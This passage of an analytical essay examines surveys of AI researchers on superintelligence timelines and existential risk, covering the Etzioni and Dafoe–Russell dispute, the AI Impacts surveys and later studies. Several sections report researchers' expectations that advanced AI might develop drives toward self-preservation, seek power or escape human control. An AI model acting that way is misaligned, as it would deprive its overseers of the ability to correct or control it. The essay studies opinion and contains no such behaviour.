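10% + (17/26 × 40%) ≈ 36%.

The estimate also depends on how long superintelligence takes to follow HLMI. The researcher gives it a 5 percent chance of arriving in the first 2 years and spreads another 45 percentage points evenly over the next 28. If HLMI arrived in 2024, 15 of those 28 years would have passed by 2041, so the chance that superintelligence had followed would be 5 percent plus 15/28 of the 45 points, or about 29 percent. If HLMI arrived in 2039, the chance would be only 5 percent. The table averages these chances over all the years in which HLMI might arrive.

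| When HLMI arrives | Chance of that | Average chance that superintelligence has followed by 2041 | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2024 | 10% | 37.9% | 3.8% |
| 2024–2041 | 26.2% | 15.3% | 4.0% |
| After 2041, or never | 63.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | 7.8% |

Our imaginary researcher therefore gives superintelligence about an 8 percent chance of arriving by 2041, and would choose "more than 25 years" from Etzioni's four answers, as two-thirds of the Fellows did. The same calculation gives 17 percent using the medians for all respondents, and 22 percent using those for the AGI group, who expected HLMI earliest. Even a typical member of the AGI group would therefore have chosen the answer that Etzioni took as a sign of not being worried.

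The 8 percent is only coincidentally close to the 7.5 percent of Fellows who expected superintelligence in 10 to 25 years, because it is one person's probability rather than a share of respondents. If Etzioni had polled a hundred copies of the imaginary researcher, all of them would have chosen "more than 25 years". The six Fellows who chose "10–25 years" must have expected superintelligence much sooner than this researcher does.

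The calculation is rough in other ways too. The person in the middle on one question need not be in the middle on the next, so nobody may have held this set of views. The AGI group expected both an early HLMI and a quick step to superintelligence. If the same people tend to expect both, opinions within each group were probably more spread out than a single set of medians suggests. Etzioni's definition of superintelligence was also stricter than Müller and Bostrom's, so the imaginary researcher's chance for it by 2041 should be somewhat below 8 percent, which makes "more than 25 years" a more natural answer.

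Dafoe and Russell were right that Etzioni's results don't refute Bostrom's. But "entirely consistent" goes too far, because Etzioni's question was too coarse to reveal most disagreements. If all 54 Fellows who chose "more than 25 years" had been thinking of the year 2500, they would have disagreed sharply with the TOP100 group, but Etzioni would still have reported 67.5 percent. The 25 percent who answered "never" fit Bostrom's results less well, since few of Müller and Bostrom's respondents ruled out even a 50 percent chance of HLMI.

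### What the most-cited researchers feared

Dafoe and Russell gave only one figure for how worried experts were, and it came from the TOP100 group. They wrote that more than half of that group's respondents saw a "substantial (at least 15 percent)" chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity.

This kind of number is useful because it is a count of people, not an average, but it is not in the paper, where Müller and Bostrom published only averages for this question. The TOP100 group's mean of 21 percent is compatible with Dafoe and Russell's figure, but the mean would also be 21 percent if 8 of the 29 had said 76 percent and the other 21 had said zero. The individual answers would show whether the figure is right. Müller and Bostrom wrote that they had put those answers online, but the results page on the PT-AI conference website now only refers readers to the paper.

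Dafoe and Russell presumably worked from those individual answers, and there's no particular reason to doubt their count. But it covers at most 29 people, so "more than half" could mean as few as 15. They wrote that Bostrom "surveyed the top 100 most cited AI researchers", without mentioning that 71 of the 100 hadn't replied. Müller and Bostrom had told these researchers in their invitation letter that the questionnaire would reflect the field's actual views only "if we get nearly everybody to express their opinion", and 29 replies out of 100 fell well short of that.

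Nobody knows how the other 71 would have answered. Müller and Bostrom sent 17 of them another request by personal email, and two responded. Both expected HLMI earlier than the group's median, the opposite of what one would predict if the sceptics had declined to answer. But two people are too few to tell us much, and Müller and Bostrom reported only their dates, not their views on harm.

Dafoe and Russell called Etzioni's survey "inferior to Bostrom's". Its questions were inferior, but its sample of leading researchers was larger and had a higher response rate. Asking Etzioni's 80 Fellows Müller and Bostrom's question about harm would have produced a better survey than either.

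Dafoe and Russell counted both "bad on balance" and "extremely bad" answers as worry, but a respondent could have chosen "bad on balance" while thinking of mass unemployment or surveillance. Only the "extremely bad" category mentions existential catastrophe, which the dispute was about. Muehlhauser, who shared Bostrom's concern, reported from the same 29 replies that AI scientists were "divided" about the impact of HLMI, thought a good outcome most likely, and gave existential catastrophe "just 8%" on average. His summary is fairer than Dafoe and Russell's. Still, 8 percent is a high probability for the end of humanity, so "few believe AI is a threat" describes these respondents poorly.

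### The other headline

Dafoe and Russell remarked that Etzioni "could just as easily" have used the headline "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable". The figure is correct, since only a quarter of the Fellows answered "never". But Dafoe and Russell chose the word "inevitable" themselves, as Etzioni did with "beyond the foreseeable horizon".

Etzioni had asked when "we will achieve" superintelligence, and the only way to reject that assumption was to answer "never". He did not offer "probably never" or "I don't know" as options. A Fellow who thought superintelligence slightly more likely than not within the next thousand years would have chosen "more than 25 years". So would one who thought that people could and should prevent it, though neither Fellow considers it inevitable. The results show little more than that three-quarters of the Fellows expect superintelligence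 eventually.

Dafoe and Russell probably did not mean the headline seriously. They used it to show how easily someone can get an alarming headline from the same four percentages.

Dafoe and Russell's own headline later changed in much the same way. It was originally "Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence", which accurately described their own views. By November 2019, when AI Impacts looked the article up, the headline had become "Yes, the Experts Are Worried about the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence". Both articles then had headlines about what experts think, and each relied on a survey that could not support its headline.

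### Meltdowns and cheap electricity

Etzioni complained that people who predict doom often fail to consider AI's benefits. Dafoe and Russell answered that Bostrom does consider them. He thinks that if people succeed in controlling AI, they will make "a compassionate and jubilant use of humanity's cosmic endowment". The cosmic endowment is his term for all the matter and energy in the universe that humanity could one day reach.

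They also thought it a bad argument in itself, whoever it was aimed at. Nuclear engineers who study how a reactor might melt down have not forgotten that reactors produce electricity. Nor is the hope of cheap electricity a reason to stop them from studying meltdowns, or from talking about them. If anything, the more people want nuclear power, the more they need someone to work on making it safe. (Dafoe and Russell's comparisons with climate change, and with the physicist Ernest Rutherford's dismissal of atomic energy in 1933, concern distant dangers rather than benefits.)

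The comparison is a good reply to the sentence in Etzioni's article, but a weaker one to the worry behind it, that frightened people would hold the technology back. That did happen to nuclear power. Italy, for example, closed all its reactors in the years after Chernobyl. Someone who shares Etzioni's concern could say that engineers should study meltdowns, but that newspapers shouldn't run a story about them every week. Dafoe and Russell didn't reply to this argument, though Etzioni had barely made it in his article.

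### Etzioni's reply

The magazine printed a short response from Etzioni, dated the same day, below the article. He was "delighted" to find that he, Dafoe and Russell seemed to agree on three critical matters.

The first was that everyone should avoid ad hominem attacks. Etzioni said he should not have quoted the anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and that he hadn't meant to endorse the comparison. He had already apologised to Bostrom by email, and Bostrom had accepted.

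The second was that scientists should use data to assess statements about the risk of AI. Etzioni called this the key point of his article, which he said had offered "unique data on this topic". But Dafoe and Russell's main complaint was that his data were not on this topic. They also hadn't agreed that data should decide the question, since they thought Bostrom's case rested on its reasoning.

The third was that the media had misrepresented the implications of Bostrom's work, though Etzioni thought a recent White House report on AI had eased the problem somewhat. All three men objected to the coverage, but for different reasons. Dafoe and Russell disliked the stories about machines that wake up and turn evil, while Etzioni disliked the suggestion that the danger was close. Etzioni also conceded more here than he acknowledged. In September he had traced the frightening headlines to Bostrom's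 work, but if the media had misrepresented that work, they were at least partly to blame.

He did not respond to the rest. He said nothing about having asked when superintelligence would arrive and then drawn a conclusion about whether it was a threat, or about Russell's answer, and he didn't explain why 25 years should be the limit of what anyone can foresee. He also did not challenge the claim that his results agreed with Bostrom's, although he could reasonably have asked to see the detailed analysis or pointed out that Dafoe and Russell's figure for worried experts came from 29 people. He wrote only that they differed on "many of the details and the intricacies of the arguments", and that time would tell.

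Later events could show when superintelligence would arrive, but not what the Fellows had thought about its dangers in March 2016. Etzioni's view of the danger was closer to his critics' than the two headlines suggest. He had granted in his interview with Carmichael that malevolent AI was worth thinking about over the long term, and Dafoe and Russell had never said it would come soon. They still disagreed about whether anyone needed to start working on the problem in 2016.

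## The third view: polls of AI researchers cannot settle the question

Etzioni, Dafoe and Russell disagreed about which survey to trust, but all of them cited one. Other people in and around the field thought nobody could learn much about superintelligence from any survey of AI researchers.

### Two refusals and a regret

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI since the 1960s, gave a keynote talk at the 2011 conference whose participants Müller and Bostrom later surveyed as their PT-AI group. He refused to fill in their questionnaire, telling them that any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided and that "even just formulating such a questionnaire is biased". Müller and Bostrom printed his reply as characteristic. They had expected such refusals, and in their invitation letter they had asked people to respond "even (or especially)" if they thought the exercise futile.

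Dreyfus could have ticked "never" for the dates. But the next questions required him to assume that HLMI would exist, so someone with his views could not answer them sensibly. Some people who did respond may have had the same trouble. In the warm-up question about research approaches, about 18 percent of respondents, or some 30 people, ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim". Yet only 2 people answered "never" when asked for the year by which HLMI had a 10 percent chance of existing. The others probably either misread the option or gave a year because they were asked for one, and both explanations are reasons to doubt the dates.

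Thomas Dietterich is a former president of the AAAI, the society whose Fellows Etzioni polled. AI Impacts invited him and about 20,000 other researchers to take its 2023 survey, but he declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complained that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. Some required respondents to assume that HLMI would be built, so almost any answer could support an alarming conclusion.

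Reporting the answer to a conditional question without the condition is misleading, but the question itself isn't biased. An insurer can ask what a flood would cost without predicting one. Dietterich's other complaint is harder to answer because it would apply even to a perfectly worded survey. He doubted that most respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis", and nobody asked them to justify their numbers. He wanted funding for research that assesses each risk and benefit carefully.

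Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took the same survey and later regretted it. The question about human extinction did not specify how AI would cause extinction, what the AI would be able to do, or when it would happen. Van Erven had to imagine a disaster before he could estimate its probability, so two researchers who both answer "5 percent" may have different disasters in mind. He also thought that such vague notions drew attention away from more urgent problems. Etzioni had used a survey to make the same complaint in 2016.

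### The record of AI predictions

Researchers have been predicting human-level AI long enough to have a track record. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) draws on a database of 257 predictions about AI made between 1950 and 2012, of which 95 gave a date. The dates varied widely, with a standard deviation (a measure of typical distance from the average) of 26 years even when those beyond 2100 were excluded. More than a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years in the future, and those that had already failed showed the same pattern as the rest.

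Psychologists who study experts would have expected this. Experts judge well when they do the same task repeatedly, can split it into parts and soon find out whether they were right. Someone who predicts human-level AI is forecasting a single event and may wait decades for feedback. Armstrong and colleagues add that it is easier to estimate how long known work will take than when a missing idea will be found. Their example of a problem that needs new insight was the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for well over a century. Forecasts of extinction are even harder to learn from, because nobody would survive to find out that a reassuring forecast was wrong.

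Eminence didn't make forecasts much more reliable either. Four people as well qualified as anyone, including Marvin Minsky and Claude Shannon, proposed the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave the field its name. They expected ten men to make a significant advance within a summer on at least one of several problems, including language and abstraction. Nine years later Dreyfus, who had no background in AI, compared the field to alchemy. He predicted that its optimism would fade and that computers would have great difficulty with the ambiguity of human language, and for decades he was right. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a sensible reader in 1965 would have mistakenly trusted the insiders.

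Dreyfus then went too far in the other direction. He wrote in 1965 that nothing could be done directly towards building intelligent machines. When he turned down the survey, around the time neural networks began to win image-recognition contests by wide margins, he still spoke of "the failure of all work in AI". Etzioni asked whether people should trust Hollywood or those closest to the field, but according to Armstrong and colleagues, there is no evidence that people are good at choosing between competing experts.

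They mistakenly reported that experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts, which would have been the most damaging of their findings. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, noticed that the data behind this finding did not record who was an expert. She explains in AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* that the mistake came from misreading a column that showed how each person arrived at a prediction. As a result, Rodney Brooks and the inventor Ray Kurzweil appeared on both sides of the comparison.

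Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them. Researchers working on artificial general intelligence (AGI) placed 54 percent of their predictions 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27 percent for other AI researchers. The samples are small, but they suggest that the predicted date depends a good deal on which experts one asks, as it did in the Müller–Bostrom survey. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, admitted the error but argued that the case against relying on experts' dates still held, because the experts disagreed widely, had often been wrong and had little chance to learn. That seems right, but the corrected data no longer support the claim that experts know nothing that other people don't.

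Researchers have done better with nearer and narrower questions. Levermore (2023) checked predictions from AI Impacts' 2016 survey of when AI would manage particular tasks. By his count, respondents expected AI to have managed 9 of the tasks by the time he checked, and it had managed 10. He also calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probability a forecaster gives and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The researchers' median forecasts scored 0.21, only slightly better than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50 percent.

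In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 people, some of them specialists in subjects such as AI or nuclear war and others "superforecasters" with a record of accurate short-term predictions. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups did about equally well overall on the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Specialists therefore had no general advantage even in three-year forecasts, and three-year questions about benchmarks or renewable energy are a poor test of anyone's ability to foresee extinction.

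### What AI researchers are experts in

People who train neural networks know what current methods can do and why they fail. Fisher and Severini (2025), who study government at Georgetown University, argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that this knowledge does not settle the larger disputes about AGI. They examine whether AGI will transform society at all, for better or worse, and argue that people disagree because they answer three questions differently: whether anything non-biological can be intelligent, how far ahead it makes sense to predict, and whether technology keeps accelerating or runs into limits.

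Their best example is a long dispute between Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis, who supplied much of the data that Kurzweil used. Kurzweil sees exponential growth in the data, while Modis sees the steep middle of an S-shaped curve that will flatten out. Knowing how to build a neural network doesn't help decide who is right. Caution doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since Modis once used an S-curve to predict that internet use would level off at around 72 percent, and in the United States it has passed 90 percent.

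Fisher and Severini also criticise Bostrom's use of surveys. They argue that the idea of a coming "singularity" was already widespread among people working on AI, so Bostrom gave an old prophecy "an air of scientific credibility" by averaging their guesses. A survey may measure how far an idea has spread rather than whether it is true. This criticism fits the AGI group better than the TOP100 group, whose median date was still 2050 although most of its members had no connection with Bostrom. It also applies to sceptics, because a Fellow who told Etzioni "never" had also picked up assumptions from somewhere.

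Fisher and Severini propose bringing in more philosophers, political theorists and other scholars who study technological change. Margaret Mitchell, an ethics researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, made a similar complaint about the 2023 AI Impacts survey, which did not draw on the main AI ethics conferences. Such scholars might well improve the arguments, but nobody has shown that they forecast better than AI researchers. Fisher and Severini also concede that some of the questions may never be fully answerable.

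If researchers agree on the technical facts, a survey could at least ask what they disagree about. Field (2025) tried this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and about 10 percent replied. Of his 111 respondents, two-thirds were academics and about ten were AI safety researchers, most of whom he found through the fellowship that funded his study.

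Field asked respondents how far they agreed with nine statements and found two clusters of views. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to think that it would have no goals of its own, that anyone could turn it off if it misbehaved, and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. Etzioni wrote something similar in 2014. Those who saw AI as an "uncontrollable agent" expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and thought that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

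The clusters are loose. Overall, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. These views are compatible, because a danger can be both real and exaggerated. But a journalist could use the 43 percent figure to support Etzioni's headline and the 77 percent figure to support Dafoe and Russell's.

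Field also tested whether respondents knew the vocabulary of AI safety. One term was "instrumental convergence", the thesis that machines with very different goals would seek the same means. Sixty-three percent had never heard of the term or had only heard of it, while 21 percent knew it well or fairly well. (Field's abstract wrongly gives 21 percent as the share who had heard of it.) A third had never heard of "the AI alignment problem", the problem of getting AI to pursue what people want, or had only heard of it.

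Field offers only thin evidence for his suggestion that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with this research than from disagreement with it. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the view that catastrophic risks are overstated was 0.23, which accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in answers. People may also read about AI safety because they are already worried. When Field gave respondents a short text to read, in some cases one by Russell, their opinions hardly changed. Fifty-one percent expected advanced AI to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, which is much of what instrumental convergence means, so many of them knew the idea but not the term.

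Still, his results support Dietterich's doubt that researchers have analyzed the risk carefully. Many who give a probability of catastrophe have probably never studied the main argument for expecting one, or the replies to it.

### Why Grace asks anyway

Grace concedes much of this. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its surveys, she lists the unreliability of experts' predictions first among the serious weaknesses. Researchers give inconsistent answers when a question is reworded, and they disagree so much that most of them must be fairly far off, though their combined judgment might still be good. She thinks the right response to the numbers is often to do more dedicated analysis urgently, rather than to act on the exact figures. Dietterich had asked for much the same thing.

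One of Grace's two reasons for running the surveys anyway is that people have often assumed or said that nobody who works in AI is worried about existential risk. If that were true, the public would have a strong reason to feel reassured. Researchers' answers show that it is false, and they would show this even if every researcher were a bad forecaster. Grace told Scientific American that surveys need not ask about this "to the exclusion of all else", but that at least one should.

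Her other reason is that governments cannot avoid guessing. Hurrying a technology along is a bet that the benefits will outweigh the harms, and regulating it tightly is a different bet. Grace would prefer a trustworthy quantitative model if one existed. Without one, she thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision.

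The first reason is very hard to dispute. The second depends on whether researchers' guesses about catastrophe contain any information, and one of Grace's own findings gives some reason to doubt that they do. In 2023, respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median chance of extinction or something similar, 5 percent, as respondents overall. AI Impacts uses this to show that the result did not come from worried people being more likely to respond, and it is good evidence for that. But it also means that the typical answer did not depend much on having thought about the question, so 5 percent may mean little more than "unlikely, but I can't rule it out".

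### Opinion about the field and opinion about the danger

A survey is good evidence of what researchers believe if the sample is fair and the question is the right one. Etzioni's headline was about what researchers believe, so he was right to think that a survey could support it, though his own did not. Grace's first reason is also about what researchers believe. A modest number of worried researchers is enough to refute "nobody is worried", but showing that "most are worried" requires a representative sample.

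Researchers' opinions are much weaker evidence about the danger itself. If researchers cannot predict when superintelligence will arrive, the Fellows' answers are no reason to think it is more than 25 years away, and the answers from Müller and Bostrom's respondents are no good reason to think it will come by 2050. A poor forecasting record does not make a catastrophe unlikely either, because it makes every estimate less certain, including the reassuring ones.

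Researchers' reasons may be more informative than the number of researchers who hold each view. Armstrong and colleagues suggested a way to use those reasons, which they called a reverse expert-opinion test. Critics had often proposed an easy way to avoid the danger from advanced AI, and each time the people warning of it could point out a flaw. If experts keep producing objections that fail, one should be wary of the next objection that looks obvious. But somebody has to judge whether an objection has failed, and Armstrong worked at Bostrom's institute. He and his colleagues did not claim that the test proved much. They thought there was solid evidence that an advanced AI could behave dangerously, but that further assumptions were needed to claim it probably would.

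## What researchers answer when asked about the danger itself

Neither Etzioni nor his critics had a survey that could support a headline about what experts believe, but others have asked researchers about the danger directly. Donald Michie's poll, published in 1973, found computer scientists split over whether the risk of a machine takeover was negligible or substantial.

It is hard to say whether researchers have become more worried since, because Michie's respondents answered in words and later ones in percentages. A researcher who puts the chance of human extinction at 5 percent could call the risk negligible, because extinction probably won't happen, or substantial, because few people would board a plane with a 5 percent chance of crashing. Also, a takeover of human affairs would not necessarily mean extinction.

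### Answers that already existed in 2016

When Etzioni's article appeared in September 2016, a survey that did ask about harm was already complete. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier, Dafoe and colleagues (2017) surveyed authors at NIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, between 3 May and 28 June 2016. Of the 1,634 people they contacted, 352 replied.

The respondents were much more junior than Etzioni's Fellows. On average, they had started a PhD less than nine years earlier, too recently for the AAAI to make most of them Fellows. They were the people doing the research, and they outnumbered Etzioni's Fellows by more than four to one, though he could have said that they were not "the people who should really know".

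Grace and colleagues reused Müller and Bostrom's question about the long-run impact of HLMI, with two changes. HLMI now had to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the worst of the five outcomes was now "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" instead of an existential catastrophe. The median answers were 20 percent for an extremely good outcome, 25 for a good one, 20 for a neutral one, 10 for a bad one and 5 for an extremely bad one. (Medians need not add up to 100.)

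Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, thought these figures were similar to those of Müller and Bostrom's TOP100 group, whose mean estimate for existential catastrophe was 8 percent. He was comparing medians with means, and he misreported the neutral figure as 40 percent, which makes the column add up to 100. He was probably still right, since a mean of 8 and a median of 5 could easily come from similar opinions.

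### A real problem, but not for now

Grace and colleagues also surveyed researchers about an argument Russell published in 2014. The argument is roughly that a highly capable AI gives people exactly what they ask for, which may not be what they want. Researchers were asked whether this pointed to an important problem and how valuable it was to work on that problem at the time.

| Is it an important problem? | Share | Value of working on it now, compared with other problems in the field | Share |
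|---|---|---|---|
| Not a real problem | 11% | Much less valuable | 22% |
| Not an important problem | 19% | Less valuable | 41% |
| Moderately important | 31% | As valuable | 28% |
| Important | 34% | More valuable | 7% |
| Among the most important in the field | 5% | Much more valuable | 1.4% |

The left half of the table counts against Etzioni's headline. Seventy percent of these researchers thought Russell had identified a problem of at least moderate importance, and only 11 percent thought it wasn't real. But in the right half, 63 percent rated work on the problem as less valuable than other work in AI, and only one in twenty put it among the field's most important problems. Those answers count against the headline that Dafoe and Russell's article later acquired, "Yes, the Experts Are Worried".

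If the same people answered both questions, at least 33% of them must have thought both that the problem was real and that other work was more useful for the time being, since 70% and 63% add up to 133%. This position is close to what Etzioni said in his interviews that autumn, though not to his headline. It is also the position Bostrom and Russell were arguing against.

The 63 percent, however, were comparing this problem with others in AI and did not necessarily think it got too much attention. When Grace and colleagues asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, 48 percent wanted more than there was and only 12 percent wanted less. Someone can think the typical AI problem deserves more effort than safety and still want more people working on safety, if hardly anyone is. The definition of safety research was also broad. It included making algorithms easier to understand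 and studying how to spread AI's benefits, which a researcher with no fear of extinction could support.

Alexander tried to estimate how many respondents accepted the whole case for worrying. By his reading, 50 percent thought that HLMI might come within ten years, 40 percent thought an intelligence explosion more likely than not, and 70 percent accepted Russell's point. Multiplying the three gives 14 percent. He had no data on individuals, and the sum works only if the three opinions are unrelated. People who accept one are probably more likely to accept the others, which would make the true figure higher. (His 50 percent is shaky too, because he took it from an average forecast rather than a count of people.)

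Even so, 14 percent is nearly three times the share who put the problem among the most important in the field. Alexander suspected that some researchers had accepted the argument but didn't act on it because that would be a lot of work and make them look weird. That may be true of some, but others may have thought that there was plenty of time, or that nobody yet knew enough to make progress.

By 2023 more researchers took Russell's problem seriously. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) repeated the question, and 54 percent chose one of the top two answers, compared with 39 percent in 2016. The comparison is a little loose because the second-highest answer appears as "important" in the first paper and "very important" in the second. Fifty-seven percent thought the problem was harder than other problems in AI, up from 33 percent. But respondents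 still did not generally think working on it today was more valuable than working on something else.

### The median that did not move

Grace ran the survey again in 2022, inviting authors from the same two conferences as before, and 738 people replied. In October 2023, Grace invited authors from six leading conferences and journals, and 2,778 replied. The table shows how respondents answered the question about the impact of HLMI.

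| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies to the survey | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Mean chance of an extremely bad outcome | – | 14% | 9% |
| Gave it at least a 10% chance | – | 48% | 38% |

The median is the easiest figure to compare across the three surveys, and it was 5 percent every time. That stability is less informative than it seems, because people give round numbers and the median tends to stay at 5 until many of them change their minds. The median can also hide large differences on either side. Grace (2022) reported that a quarter of respondents that year put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero, while nearly half put it at 10 percent or more. She also noted that Baobao Zhang and colleagues got a median of only 2 percent from a similar but not identical question.

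Between 2022 and 2023 the mean fell by more than a third, while the median did not change. The share of respondents giving at least 10 percent dropped by ten percentage points, which is too much to attribute to chance with 559 answers to this question in the first year and 2,704 in the second. The 2023 survey covered more conferences and journals, but this probably doesn't explain the drop, because where Grace and colleagues checked, the 2023 respondents from the original two conferences held very similar opinions to everyone else. Researchers also gave slightly less probability to extremely good outcomes, so they did not simply become more optimistic.

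Grace had meanwhile begun to worry that "extremely bad" was ambiguous, and that some respondents had been thinking of disasters well short of extinction. In 2022 she added two questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and in 2023 she and her colleagues added a third. Each respondent saw at most one of the three.

| Probability that this outcome results from | 2022: median (mean) | Answers | 2023: median (mean) | Answers |
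|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% (15.7%) | 149 | 5% (16.2%) | 1,321 |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% (20.5%) | 162 | 10% (19.4%) | 661 |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | not asked | – | 5% (14.4%) | 655 |

These answers show no fall in worry between the two years. But so few people answered in 2022 that a drop of three points in the mean could easily have gone unnoticed. (Campaigners nonetheless made much of the 2022 results.)

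The second row of the table is odd because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Grace suggested in 2022 that the two groups of respondents might have differed slightly, with both medians close to the divide between 5 and 10. The gap appeared again in 2023 with many more respondents, so chance is a poor explanation. People may give higher answers when the question describes how the disaster happens, because that makes it easier to imagine.

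Grace and colleagues report that between 38 and 51 percent of respondents in 2023 gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The 38 percent comes from the question about the impact of HLMI. The 51 percent must come from the question about losing control, because that is the only one with a median of 10. The range spans the results of four different questions, of which each respondent answered at most two, and is not a margin of error around one result. Three of the four questions also cover disempowerment, so "a 10 percent chance of human extinction" does not quite describe those respondents' answers.

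68 percent thought good outcomes from HLMI more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48 percent gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance. Likewise, 59 percent of those who thought bad outcomes more likely gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5 percent chance. A researcher who gives a good result a 70 percent chance, a neutral one 20 percent and human extinction 10 percent would still count as an optimist.

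Asking whether AI researchers are optimists therefore doesn't help much. In 2023, 58 percent of them gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance. Etzioni's subtitle is very hard to reconcile with that figure unless "threat" means something that will probably happen. Dafoe and Russell's "more than half" of the TOP100 group can't be compared with any of these figures, because it used a higher threshold and also counted outcomes that were merely bad.

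### Who worries, and about what

Concern is spread fairly evenly across the field. In 2023, researchers in companies and in universities gave the same median chance of extinction or disempowerment, 5 percent. The median was 10 percent among people who took their first degree in Asia and 5 percent among those who took it in Europe or North America. It was 9 percent among respondents who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines and 5 percent among those who had hardly thought about them, though the first group may have thought about them more because they were already worried.

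An appendix table in the 2023 paper almost certainly contains a mistake that makes the link with prior thought look far stronger. It lists 71 percent of those who had thought a lot as giving an extremely bad outcome more than a 10 percent chance. Another table on the same question puts that group's median at 5 percent, but if 71 percent had answered more than 10, the median would also be more than 10.

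Grace and colleagues also asked about some steps in Bostrom's argument. Respondents seem to have found the argument for a fast takeoff plausible but still thought one unlikely. In all three surveys, the median respondent thought the case for an intelligence explosion was about as likely as not to be broadly correct, but the median probability that machines would be vastly better than humans within two years of HLMI was only 10 percent.

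Researchers were more doubtful that machines will seek power, which Bostrom expected of agents with almost any goal. In 2023 Grace and colleagues listed eleven traits and asked how likely it was that at least some of the most advanced AI systems in 2043 would have each one. Eighty-two percent of respondents thought it likely or very likely that such systems would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals. "Take actions to attain power" was the only trait for which the median answer was below an even chance.

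Researchers also worry about many things besides extinction. Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 of the 2023 respondents how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Eighty-six percent thought the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern. Seventy-nine percent said the same of the manipulation of public opinion, 73 percent of dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses, 73 percent of authoritarian rulers controlling their populations, and 71 percent of economic inequality. Etzioni had wanted people to pay more attention to everyday harms like these, and most researchers evidently took them seriously. These answers do not show that such harms matter more to researchers than extinction, because a scenario could deserve concern by being very likely or very bad.

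### What worries researchers most

AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, but the results do not seem to be out. In summer 2025, forum user AlexChalk (2025) was still looking for something newer than the 2023 edition in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) review earlier surveys of the field in *What are AI researchers worried about?* but discuss no edition after 2023.

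O'Donovan and colleagues had run their own survey. In June and July 2024 they invited 99,516 people, chosen at random from authors who had posted AI papers on a preprint server, and analysed 4,260 replies. They first published the results in March 2025 as *Visions, values, voices*. The answers predate the "reasoning" models that OpenAI and its rivals began to release a few months after the survey.

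They designed it partly in reaction to AI Impacts. They thought Grace and colleagues treated researchers as people with privileged knowledge of the future, and obscured how uncertain and divided the field is by asking for probabilities. The second complaint seems unfair, because the AI Impacts surveys found that a quarter of researchers gave an extremely bad outcome no chance while nearly half gave it 10 percent or more.

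O'Donovan and colleagues asked whether AI's benefits outweighed its risks, but did not ask for probabilities. Only 9 percent of respondents thought the risks were greater. According to Tech Brew (2025), 54 percent saw more benefits and 33 percent thought the two were about equal. In a 2023 British government survey, 28 percent of the public thought the risks were greater, so researchers are a good deal more positive than the public.

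O'Donovan and colleagues also asked an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted the 3,718 answers into 51 categories, assigning each answer to as many as three. Malicious use came first with 10.6 percent, followed by misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and job loss (7.1). Existential risk got 3.4 percent, or roughly 125 people. They regard this as a corrective to the attention that existential risk gets from the press and policymakers.

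The 3.4 percent depends somewhat on how the categories were drawn. "Alignment and control" (4.0 percent), "advanced AI" (2.0), "safety" (1.6) and "disempowerment" (1.0) were counted separately. One answer under "disempowerment" concerned the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI systems become more capable, which AI Impacts would have counted together with extinction. With the 3.4 percent, the five categories add up to 12 percent. This is an upper limit, because some answers fell into more than one category and some people who mentioned advanced AI may have had something milder in mind. The true share of researchers whose main worry is a loss of control to machines probably lies between 3 and 12 percent. That is not an unusually small group, since no category got more than 11 percent.

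More importantly, the question was about people's greatest worry. Few homeowners would name fire as their greatest worry about their house, though nearly all of them insure against it. Every researcher in the survey could have put the chance of extinction at 5 percent and the result might still have been 3.4 percent, because most people worry more about things that are already happening. The answers are therefore compatible with those AI Impacts received. They show that existential risk is rarely researchers' greatest worry, which supports Etzioni's view of priorities, but they don't show that researchers think the risk is small.

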